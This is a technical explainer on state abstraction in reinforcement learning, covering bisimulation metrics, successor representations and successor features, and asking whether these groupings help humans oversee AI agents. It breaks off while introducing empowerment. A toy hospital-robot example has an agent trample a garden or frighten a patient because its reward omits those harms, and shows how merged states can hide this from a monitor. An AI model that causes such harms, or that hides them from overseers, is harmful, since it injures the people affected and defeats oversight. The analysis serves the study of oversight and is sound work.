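# Grouping states by what can be reached from them, and whether it helps people oversee AI agents

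## What does it mean for an agent to treat two situations as the same?

State abstraction groups many detailed situations into fewer, simpler ones, so that an agent can plan and learn without tracking every difference between them. An agent here is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a delivery robot. In all but very small worlds, an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so to apply what it has learned, it needs a rule for which situations count as alike. The rule also matters to the overseer, the person or institution responsible for understanding, approving and correcting what the agent does. An agent that relies on the rule behaves the same way in situations that the rule groups together, even when the overseer cares a good deal about the difference.

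Four families of methods group situations by what can follow from them. Bisimulation metrics measure how far two situations differ in the rewards they give and in where they lead. Successor representations describe a situation by the situations an agent is likely to visit after it. Options are courses of action lasting several steps, and they group situations by where each option can start and stop. Attainable-utility measures compare situations by how well an agent could still pursue various goals from them.

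### States, actions and value

All four families use the same model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of actions and a set of states, where each state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For every state and action, it gives a number called the reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action (Abel, 2020, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*).

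A state is a complete description only of what the model includes. If the designer of a delivery robot leaves the condition of the flower beds out of the model, two situations that differ only in their flower beds are already the same state, even before any abstraction is applied.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they earn, counting later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step from now counts as 0.9, and one that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect from there. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total if the agent takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards:

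Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q.

Nothing outside the reward enters these equations. Abel adopts Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis as a working assumption. It says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. A designer who accepts the hypothesis still has to include the right things in the signal, and a small example shows what happens when they don't.

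### A robot with medicine to deliver

A hospital robot at S must deliver medicine. It can cross a garden (action g), cut through a ward (action w), or go outside and around (action r). The discount factor is 0.9. Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Situation | g | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Medicine not yet delivered | T, 1 | H, 1 | W, 0 |
| W | Robot outside, medicine not yet delivered | K, 1 | K, 1 | K, 1 |
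| K | Delivered, nothing harmed | T, 0 | K, 0 | K, 0 |
| H | Delivered, a patient woken and frightened | T, 0 | K, 0 | K, 0 |
| T | Delivered, garden trampled | T, 0 | T, 0 | T, 0 |

The values come from working backwards. T, H and K pay nothing and lead only to one another, so each has value 0. Every action in W pays 1 and leads to K, so W has value 1. That leaves the three choices at S:

- Q(S, g) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
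- Q(S, w) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- Q(S, r) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The robot therefore tramples the garden or frightens the patient, depending on how its designer breaks ties. It rejects the harmless route only because that route takes one step longer, and it would do so under any discount factor below 1. A small penalty for each of the two harms, slightly more than 0.1, would make the robot take the harmless route.

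In the table, action w or r leads from H to K, "nothing harmed", although a patient has just had a fright. The state describes only the present moment, so this model has no record of a fright that has passed. T, however, is permanent because no action leads out of it.

### Three grounds for merging states

A state abstraction is a function that maps each detailed state to an abstract state, merging the states that it maps to the same one. The agent receives only the abstract state, and uses it to learn and choose actions. Abel gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. A grid N cells wide and M cells long has N × M positions, but the sideways coordinate doesn't affect how to reach the exit, and dropping it leaves M abstract states. To plan with these, the agent also needs rewards and transition probabilities for each group, which it gets by taking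 a weighted average over the group's members. This average describes none of the members well when they differ in ways that matter.

Merging too few states is also a problem. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) compares three ways of grouping the same five states. If each state is kept separate, nothing the agent learns in one helps it in another. Grouping all five together lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to the rest immediately, but makes its predictions inaccurate. Grouping by long-term behaviour falls between the two, and most of the theory concerns how to define "behaviour" for this purpose.

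Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman gave the standard answers in a 2006 paper, which lists five grounds for merging states, from finest to coarsest. Three are enough to show the range.

The finest notion of sameness, called bisimulation, requires the same rewards and dynamics. Two states are the same if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. Merging these states preserves the one-step model, so an analyst who has only the merged states can still work out the rewards from any policy that acts the same way within each group, including bad policies.

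A coarser criterion treats two states as the same if the optimal action value Q(s, a) is equal in both for every action a. Suppose every action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, while every action in another gives no reward and leads to W, where the robot then receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each action is worth 0.9 in both states. This criterion therefore allows the two states to be merged, while bisimulation forbids it because their dynamics differ. Merging them preserves how much each action is worth, but not when the reward arrives or by what route.

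The coarsest criterion treats two states as the same if they share an optimal action. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, looked for states that could be merged this way in a simulated taxi task with 500 states. Until the taxi picks up its passenger, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best move, so states that differ only in destination can be grouped together. The taxi would drive just as well with these states merged, but a dispatcher couldn't tell from the group where it would go after the pickup.

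Merging states because they share an optimal action can also mislead the agent itself. Jong and Stone give a toy case with two actions and, in effect, two steps. One action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the agent then gets a reward of 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can get at most 1 more. The totals are 3 and 2, so the first action is better. But the two second-step states share an optimal action, and an agent that merges them treats both actions as leading to the same state. It therefore picks the one with the immediate reward of 1. The merged states can still represent the best policy, but the agent can't learn that policy from them.

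*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, states that an agent planning over states merged by dynamics or by optimal action values finds a policy that is also optimal in the original problem. If states are merged only by optimal action, the policy may not be optimal. Requiring merged states to share both the best action and its value restores the guarantee for planning. Coarser groupings are still attractive because they leave far fewer states. In an example world from the paper, each state includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible settings, and the number of states grows with d². Merging by optimal action values reduces this to growth in proportion to d. Merging by optimal action keeps only the agent's horizontal position, so the number of states does not grow with d, but a planner that uses the merged states gets a suboptimal policy.

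Exact equality is rare outside toy problems, so designers accept near matches, and the resulting loss in value can be large. Abel gives a bound for merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε: the agent loses no more than 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value when the largest reward is 1. At γ = 0.9 that is 200ε, so a tolerance of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.2. Typical losses may be far smaller than this worst case. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, splits the error in an agent's value estimates into a part due to unfinished learning and a part due to the abstraction. He proposes that an agent start with coarse groups and refine them once the first part has shrunk to the size of the second. On small benchmark problems, this gave near-optimal results while discarding much of the detail about states and actions, though reward still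 determined which details to discard.

In the hospital, merging by rewards and dynamics puts T, H and K together, because all three give no reward and lead only to one another. S and W each stay in their own group. Merging by optimal action values gives the same three groups. Merging by optimal action can put all five states into one group, since g is among the best actions everywhere. None of these mergers is a mistake by the planner's standards. The robot loses no reward by treating a trampled garden, a frightened patient and a clean delivery as the same outcome.

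### Three tests for oversight

An overseer needs something else from a grouping. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

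*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize risks, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Grouping states can help only with the knowledge. Three tests cover what an overseer would want to know from a grouping.

One question is whether the overseer can predict the agent. The action values in the hospital example allow this fairly well, since they rule out the outside route. But g and w are tied at 1, so to know whether to warn the gardener or the ward, the overseer also needs the tie-breaking rule, which is not part of the values.

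Merging states can also keep an overseer from noticing when the agent goes wrong, since, as Gaube and colleagues point out, catching errors depends on how detectable they are. A monitoring screen might show only the groups formed by rewards and dynamics. One step after leaving S by the garden or the ward, the robot would appear in the group {T, H, K}, and the job would look finished. The outside route is the only one that harms nobody, but one step after taking it the robot would appear in W with the medicine still on board, so it is the only route that would look like a problem.

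The remaining test is whether the overseer can still see the differences that matter to them. Those differences come from professional standards, the law and the people affected, and a designer may have put few of them into the reward. An agent can be perfectly predictable and still fail this test. If the designer breaks every tie in favour of g, all five states fit in one group with one instruction, "take g". An overseer who reads that description will predict every move the robot makes, but the description doesn't mention the garden.

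## When are two states interchangeable for a given reward?

Bisimulation, the strictest of the three grounds for merging states, began as a way to compare computer programs. Robin Milner and David Park introduced it around 1980 in concurrency theory, which studies programs that run at the same time. Two states of a program are bisimilar if every move from either one has a matching move from the other, and the matching moves lead to bisimilar states. Because the definition is recursive, two states that match for ten steps are still not bisimilar if they differ at the eleventh.

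Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended the idea to programs with random transitions. In 2003 Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig extended it to MDPs by adding rewards. This was a minor modification mathematically, as Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, but it meant that which differences between states counted now depended on the reward.

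Givan, Dean and Greig also gave a procedure for finding the groups. It starts with all the states in one group and splits them wherever rewards differ. It then splits any group whose members differ in their probabilities of leading to each group, and repeats this until nothing splits. In the hospital example, the first split gives the familiar groups S, W and {T, H, K}, and nothing splits after that.

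### Why exact equality is brittle

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows that a tiny change in rewards or transition probabilities can break exact bisimulation. Its example has four states and one action, and only the state v can give a reward. If v gives no reward, all four states are bisimilar, because there are no rewards to tell them apart. If v gives even a tiny reward, it forms its own group, and two of the other states, s and t, are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to v.

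In practice those chances are estimates. Two states that behave identically in the world may have estimated probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501, and exact bisimulation then separates them. In the hospital example, if a measurement error gave every action in H a reward of 0.001, H would leave the group {T, H, K}. An overseer could then distinguish the frightened patient again, but rounding the reward to zero would put H back in the group.

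### A distance between states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. It is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it changes smoothly as rewards and probabilities change. The version below comes from Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, a follow-up that dates from 2006. It measures distance in units of reward:

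d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ M(s, s′, a)

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second term, M is the transport distance between the next states reached by taking action a in s and in s′.

Suppose the probabilities of the next states are heaps of earth with a total weight of 1. The transport distance between two such distributions is the least work needed to reshape one set of heaps into the other. The work of moving earth from one state to another is its weight times the distance between the two states.

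Say an action leads from one state to W or K with equal probability, and from another state to W with probability 0.2 and K with probability 0.8. Moving a weight of 0.3 from W to K turns the first pattern into the second. If W and K lie 1 apart, the earth mover's distance between the patterns is 0.3. Now replace K with T in the second pattern only. The distance is still 0.3, because T and K lie 0 apart and moving weight between them adds nothing. Total variation, a simpler measure, counts how much weight has to move but ignores how far. It puts this last pair of patterns 0.8 apart, even though 0.5 of that comes from moving weight between K and T, which the planner treats as the same.

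The distance d appears on both sides of the equation because the earth mover's distance is itself computed from d. The equation can be solved by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

The exact method takes a lot of computing. With a discount factor of 0.9, it took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states and about 17 minutes on a 64-state problem in which a robot fetches coffee. It failed on a grid with 100 states. When Ferns and colleagues estimated the transport distances from ten sampled transitions per state and action, the 100-state grid took about ten minutes. On the problems where they could compare the two methods, sampling gave groups almost as good as the exact ones. Total variation took less than six seconds but produced much worse groups.

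### Why the distance limits the difference in value

Planners use the metric because of one guarantee. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Ferns and colleagues prove this by induction. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest expected discounted reward an agent can collect from s in n steps, and let dₙ be the distances after n rounds of the calculation. Both start at zero, so the inequality holds for n = 0. Suppose it holds for some n, and give the agent one more step. In each state the agent picks the action with the best total. The two best totals can't differ by more than the largest difference under any single action, so it is enough to compare the two states one action at a time.

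For a given action, the totals can differ in their immediate rewards, which are the first term of the equation, and in their averages of Vₙ over the next states. To bound the difference in averages, take a way of moving probability from one next-state distribution to the other that achieves the transport distance. Moving a small amount of probability from u to v changes the average by that amount times the difference between Vₙ(u) and Vₙ(v), which is at most dₙ(u, v) by assumption. Summed over all the moves, the averages differ by at most the transport distance. The totals for the action therefore differ by at most the reward difference plus γ times the transport distance. The largest value of this bound over all actions is dₙ₊₁, so the inequality holds for n + 1, and letting n grow gives the result for V.

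A similar bound covers approximate merging. If a designer picks some seed states and merges each with the states within ε of it, the optimal value of a merged state differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

The guarantee runs in one direction only. A small distance rules out a large difference in value, but a large distance doesn't imply one.

### The hospital robot's distances

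Every action in the hospital has a certain outcome, so the transport distance is the distance between the two next states. The calculation takes two rounds.

In the first round, only immediate rewards count. T, H and K are 0 apart. S and W are each 1 from those three, and 1 from each other because the outside route r gives a reward of 0 in S and 1 in W. In the second round, the distance from S to W grows to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because r leads from S to W and from W to K, and W and K are 1 apart. No distances change in later rounds.

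Merging states at distance zero from each other leaves three abstract states. The abstract graph shows only that from S, the robot can deliver now, by action g or w, or a step later, by action r. Going to the garden and going to the ward now count as the same move.

Now suppose the designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every step the robot spends in T. The garden never recovers, so the penalty recurs forever, and the distance from T to K becomes 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The distance from H to K stays at 0.

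| Pair | Distance | Difference in value | Distance with the garden charge | Difference in value with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and K | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| H and K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W and K | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| S and K | 1 | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |
| S and W | 1.9 | 0 | 5.95 | 0 |

With the penalty, the reward depends on whether the robot crosses the garden, but it still doesn't account for the patient. The penalty also breaks the tie at S. Crossing the garden is now worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, while the ward is still worth 1 and the outside route 0.9, so the robot always cuts through the ward. A designer who fixed only the harm that someone complained about would therefore have made the harm to the patient certain.

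Penalizing a step in H by 0.5 as well would separate H from K, but only by 0.5. This doesn't necessarily mean the fright is a tenth as bad as the trampled garden, because the model has no record of the fright after one step. The distance depends on how long a harm stays in the model's record as well as how heavily the designer penalized it.

### Distances for one policy

The penalty for trampling the garden also raises the distance between W and K to 5.5, although their values still differ by only 1. In W, action g only delivers the medicine, but in K it tramples the garden. A sensible robot would not cross the garden after delivering the medicine, but the metric still counts that action because it takes the worst case over all actions.

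In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro introduced a version that considers only what the agent actually does. It averages the rewards and the next states over the actions that a given policy π would take:

dᵖ(s, s′) = |Rᵖ(s) − Rᵖ(s′)| + γ Mᵖ(s, s′)

The superscript marks averages under the policy. This distance bounds differences in the value of following π, not differences in optimal value. For a robot that takes w everywhere, W and K are again 1 apart, even with the garden charge. This distance also takes less computation, because there is no maximum over actions.

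The policy-dependent distance can hide differences that matter to an overseer. Suppose the rewards are the original ones and the robot takes g in S and w everywhere else. From S it crosses the garden, earns 1 for the delivery, and then earns nothing. From W it also earns 1 and then nothing, but it ends in K. The distance between S and W is therefore 0, even though only the route from S tramples the garden. The distance also ignores the outside route, since this robot never takes it, so the groups don't show an overseer what the robot could have done instead.

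A variant called MICo needs even less computation because it pairs the next states at random instead of searching for the best way to match them. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that the MICo distance between two states is still at least as large as the difference in their values under the policy, but that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Neural networks trained with MICo learn a reduced distance, with these self-distances subtracted, which can be smaller than the true difference in value. For this reduced distance, Castro and colleagues derive a weaker bound with an extra term added.

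### Learning to ignore the background

Policy-dependent distances became popular in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act from raw input such as camera images. Most of an image is irrelevant to the task, and the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, can waste much of its capacity on details such as clouds and leaves.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder to make the distance between two situations' codes equal the policy-dependent distance between the situations. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, encodes pairs of past observations and adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between each pair's codes closer to the difference in reward plus the discounted transport distance between the predicted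 next codes. The method models the predictions as bell curves to make the transport distance easy to calculate.

The first tests used simulated robots with natural videos playing behind them, and a simulated highway drive. The encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day, and handled moving backgrounds better than existing methods that reconstructed whole images. The paper also lists car types among the details a good encoder should ignore. An ambulance is a type of car, so whether it is safe to ignore car type depends on whether the reward includes giving way to ambulances.

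Later work gives these results less support. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-learning methods with simpler baselines across 370 task configurations, measuring both how well each encoder filtered out noise and how much reward the agent earned. Greyscale background videos, a common test in earlier papers, added little difficulty. Two baselines that use no metric did surprisingly well. When the researchers trained an encoder on the metric alone, the metric helped only marginally. Much of the success of SimSR, a leading method, came from learning to predict its own next code and from rescaling the codes to a standard length.

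The approximations that made the original metric practical also weakened the property that made it attractive for filtering noise. If two observations differ only in irrelevant noise, the original metric puts them exactly 0 apart. The policy-dependent version does so only if the policy ignores the noise, which a half-trained policy may not. Luo and colleagues prove both results. The original MICo paper shows that MICo generally doesn't give a distance of 0 unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

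### A revised reward gap

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a fault in the policy-dependent distance itself. In their toy case, a policy in one state chooses at random between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In a second state it does the same, but a different action gives the reward of 1. The average reward is one half in both states, so the distance between them is 0, even though the policy acts differently in each.

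Their revision compares the rewards for each pair of actions first, then takes the average. With a discount factor of 0.9, this puts the two states about 0.59 apart. But the formula draws the two actions independently, so comparing the first state with itself also pairs a 0 with a 1 half of the time, and gives the same reward gap as comparing it with the second state.

A further change lets the learning process adjust the relative weight of present rewards and future states during training. The researchers added both changes to MICo and SimSR and tested them on nine control tasks learned from images. Before the changes, each method did worse on seven of the nine tasks than DrQ-v2, the image-based learner it was built on. Afterwards, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. On the hardest version of a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, MICo's score rose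 from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857. Each score averages only three training runs, and the original methods varied a lot between runs, but the direction of the change is consistent across the tasks.

### Distances without a discount

All of these distances rely on a discount factor below 1. Many tasks, such as reaching a goal or keeping a machine running for years, have no natural discount. In the hospital example, setting γ to 1 reduces the equation for T and K to d(T, K) = d(T, K), which every number satisfies.

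Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, solve this by defining the distance between two states as the value of a game. A challenger tries to expose a difference between the states, and a matcher tries to hide it. The challenger picks one of the states and an action there. The matcher then picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play moves on to the next pair. The distance is the total score when both sides play optimally.

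If the matcher must answer with the same action, the game gives the original metric. If the matcher can answer with any action, the game gives a more lenient metric, called lax bisimulation, which can merge mirror-image states where "left" in one corresponds to "right" in the other.

In the hospital example without discounting, a challenger facing T and K can never score, so the distance between them is 0. If each step in T carries a penalty of 0.5, the challenger scores 0.5 on every step forever, so the distance is infinite.

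Two states can be infinitely far apart even when each is reachable from the other. Zurek and colleagues describe a ring of states in which the agent can only stay put or move anticlockwise. Any two different states in the ring are infinitely far apart, even on the lenient metric, because the challenger can keep switching which position it controls and never let the two meet. Fixing which position the challenger controls removes the problem, provided that every action has some chance of leaving the agent where it is. The resulting distance has a direction, from s to s′, and bounds only how much better s can be than s′.

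The paper is mostly theory. Its one experiment computes distances for ten random MDPs of ten states each, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. An established algorithm for solving games needed far fewer iterations than the usual repeated calculation. That is useful for small models, but the theory doesn't yet extend to camera images.

### Variational bisimulation

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original relation instead of using distances. Its method, VIBES, trains an encoder whose code must predict the reward and the next code. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the next code from the full history of observations. If the adversary does better, the encoder has discarded relevant information, and training pushes it to keep that information. A limit on how much the code can hold pushes the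 encoder to drop everything else. Only experiments support the claim that it does so, since an encoder that kept everything would also satisfy the theory.

The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play behind a simulated robot while the robot's colour and the camera angle keep changing. VIBES averaged 701 points over six tasks, and the next-best method scored 599. DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose learner that reconstructs images, scored 277, and Deep Bisimulation for Control scored 68. Replacing the adversary in VIBES with image reconstruction cut its average to 417, so the training objective accounts for much of the gain.

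Freed and colleagues also looked at which images the encoder had grouped together. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, they found the five images whose codes were closest to each image's code. Only 8% of those neighbours shared the image's background, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the background completely would score about 1%.

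In the arm-reaching task, the encoder grouped together positions that differ only by a rotation of the arm and target, although no one had asked for this, because the same movements solve them. The reward doesn't depend on which way the arm points, but the direction would matter to a person standing on one side of it.

VIBES discards whatever doesn't influence the reward, so an engineer has to retrain the encoder whenever the reward changes. The researchers name this as a limit of the method. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise finds that bisimulation mainly keeps the features that the reward depends on. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term and groups states by their dynamics alone, so that one encoder can serve many tasks. Without the reward term, the only solution to the fixed-point equation puts every pair of states at distance 0, so a method of this kind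 needs some other signal to tell states apart.

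## What is captured by grouping states by their likely or controllable futures?

Where the agent goes next is one way to tell states apart without a reward. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that what an agent learns in one state should carry over to another to the extent that the two lead to similar states. His successor representation describes each state by how often the agent is expected to visit every state from there on, with later visits counting less.

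States that are close on a map can have different likely futures. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and Precup, 2021) gives the example of an agent in a grid with walls. A point just behind a wall can be close in a straight line even if the agent needs a long detour to get there. The successor representation puts that point far away.

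### The successor matrix

The successor representation is a matrix with a row and a column for every state:

M(s, s′) = the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows policy π

The starting moment counts as a visit to s. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under π, and let I be the identity matrix, which places the agent in its starting state. Then Pᵏ gives the agent's probable whereabouts after k steps, and adding up all the steps gives

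M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

An agent can learn the matrix without knowing P. After each move from s to s′, it shifts the row for s slightly towards a target, which is γ times the current row for s′ with 1 added to the entry for s.

If the hospital robot chooses among g, w and r at random with equal chances, its matrix at γ = 0.9 is:

| From | S | W | K | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.3 | 1.125 | 0.3 | 7.275 |
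| W | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 6.75 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 10, because the robot is in exactly one state at each step and the weights of the steps sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In K, two of the three actions leave the robot where it is, so the expected number of visits to K is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 2.5. The other 7.5 are visits to T.

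Each visit to a state earns that state's reward, so the value of following the policy is the matrix multiplied by the rewards:

Vᵖ(s) = Σ M(s, s′) Rᵖ(s′)

Rᵖ, the average reward under the policy, is 2/3 in S, 1 in W and 0 elsewhere. The value of S is therefore 1 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.97.

This split keeps the dynamics in M and the reward in R, so changing the reward doesn't require recomputing M. With the earlier penalty of 0.5 for every step in T, the value of K becomes −0.5 × 7.5 = −3.75. But this is the value if the robot keeps acting at random. If it responded to the penalty by avoiding the garden, it would be following a different policy, with a different matrix.

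### How far apart the rows are

A simple way to compare two states is to add up the absolute differences between their rows. The table shows this sum for the random policy and for a policy that never takes g.

| Pair | Random policy | Policy that never takes g |
|---|---|---|
| K and T | 5 | 20 |
| H and K | 2 | 2 |
| W and K | 2 | 2 |

Each row adds up to 10, so the largest possible distance is 20. A robot that never takes g stays in K forever, so its future from K has nothing in common with its future from T. The random robot soon tramples the garden even if it starts from K, so its futures from K and T are much alike. An overseer who used this distance to measure harm to the garden would get a figure a quarter as large for the careless robot as for the careful one.

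H and K are 2 apart only because the matrix counts the visit at the present moment. Each action leads to the same place from both, so their rows are otherwise identical under either policy. *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation* (Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2022) defines the matrix with a sum that starts at the next step instead. That convention puts H and K 0 apart, so the distance no longer reflects the patient's fear.

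W and K are also 2 apart, although the medicine is still on board in W. The matrix contains no rewards, so undelivered medicine counts the same as a frightened patient.

### From rows to groups

A designer forms abstract states by clustering states with similar rows. Attali and colleagues give the example of two rooms of 8 × 8 cells joined by a single open cell. An agent wandering at random takes a long time to find the opening, so rows are similar within a room but differ between rooms. When the researchers added a skill that follows the walls, distances between cells shrank considerably, even though the layout was the same, because the agent could now move between rooms more easily.

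Attali and colleagues trained a neural network to cluster states and tested it on a grid with four rooms. With data from random exploration, the groups matched the rooms. With data from an expert heading for the bottom right corner, or from an agent with two ready-made skills for leaving the first room, the network instead grouped together the states where those behaviours begin. In another test, every state carried a bit that changed at random on each visit, and the network still found groups that reflected where the agent could go.

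The training objective has a trivial solution that sets everything to zero, like the all-zero distance that solves the bisimulation equation without rewards. To avoid this, training pushes the network towards groups of similar size. Such groups also divide a large planning problem into parts of similar difficulty and give the designer natural places to build multi-step skills. But a rare state such as H could easily end up inside a larger group, even if it is important.

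Results also depend on the clustering method. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) compares three methods and gets the best results from spectral clustering, which looks for weak links in the network of states. Spectral clustering found accurate groups after fewer training episodes than the other two.

### Choosing what to count

Counting visits to every state is impractical when there are millions of states. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) adds up features instead. A feature is any number that the designer records at each step, such as 1 if the medicine has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. The successor features of an action are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

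Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, where φ lists the features and w their weights. The value of an action is then the same weighted sum of the totals, which the paper writes as ψ:

Qᵖ(s, a) = ψᵖ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues note that this allows any reward, because a designer can make the reward itself a feature. Once the features are fixed, though, changing the weights can produce only rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

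If the hospital designer records only one feature, "delivered", which is 1 in K, H and T and 0 in S and W, then K, H and T merge. Once the robot enters one of these three states, it stays among them, so all three have a total of 10 under every policy. No choice of weights can then penalize trampling the garden. Adding a feature for the trampled garden separates T, whose total for it is 10, from K and H, whose totals are 7.5 under the random policy. H and K stay merged until someone adds a feature for the patient.

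Successor features also make depending on a single policy less of a problem. An agent can keep a library of policies, use each policy's successor features to estimate the value of every action under a new reward, and take the action with the highest estimate under any policy. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as every policy in the library, apart from a possible shortfall due to estimation errors.

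Suppose the hospital robot has successor features only for the policy of taking w everywhere, and these features cover the delivery and both harms. The designer now sets a penalty of 0.5 for every step in T or H. The weighted sums at S are −3.5 for g (as before), 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for w, and 0.9 for r. The robot therefore switches to r, the harmless outside route, without further learning.

A designer can also derive the features from the reward. The method in *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) first groups states with equal immediate rewards and uses those groups as features. It then splits any group whose members have different successor features, and repeats this until the groups predict future rewards. Givan, Dean and Greig's procedure for bisimulation works in much the same way, and in the hospital example both would produce the groups S, W and {T, H, K}.

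### Putting the reward into the matrix

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study a matrix that contains the reward from the start. They call it the default representation, a name and idea they take from work in neuroscience by Piray and Daw. Its relation to the successor representation is easiest to see when both are sums over all the paths from s to s′:

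M(s, s′) = Σ P(path) × γ^(number of steps)

Z(s, s′) = Σ P(path) × exp(total reward along the path / λ)

M gives less weight to longer paths, while Z gives less weight to paths whose total reward is more negative. The theory behind Z has no discounting and requires a negative reward in every state except the final ones. It also penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy, with the penalty scaled by λ. With λ at 1.3, as in one set of experiments, changing the reward for one step from −1 to −20 divides a path's weight in Z by about two million and doesn't change its weight in M.

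If every state has the same negative reward, and the default policy is the one used to compute M, then M and Z have the same eigenvectors. These are patterns across the states, which researchers use to measure how far apart states are, among other things. When rewards vary between states, the eigenvectors differ. Tse and colleagues built four grid worlds in which most steps carried a penalty of 1, some squares carried a penalty of 20, and the shortest route to the goal crossed the high-penalty squares. They then gave learning agents bonus rewards based on the leading eigenvector of each matrix. Bonuses from M steered agents along the shortest route, while bonuses from Z steered them around the high-penalty squares and led to significantly more reward.

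In exchange, the default representation is less flexible. It can be reused only when reward changes are confined to the final states, whereas successor features can revalue a policy when the reward changes anywhere. Tse and colleagues also report numerical problems caused by the exponentials, and their experiments use worlds small enough to list every state. Like a bisimulation metric, Z can reflect only the harms that the designer has included in the reward.

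### What an agent could bring about

A successor matrix describes what happens if the agent follows a particular policy. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much the agent could influence what happens. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

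The definition comes from information theory. Treat the agent's sequence of actions, A, as a message, and the state it later senses, S′, as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the signal can carry about the message:

E(s) = the largest I(A; S′ | s), over all probability distributions on A

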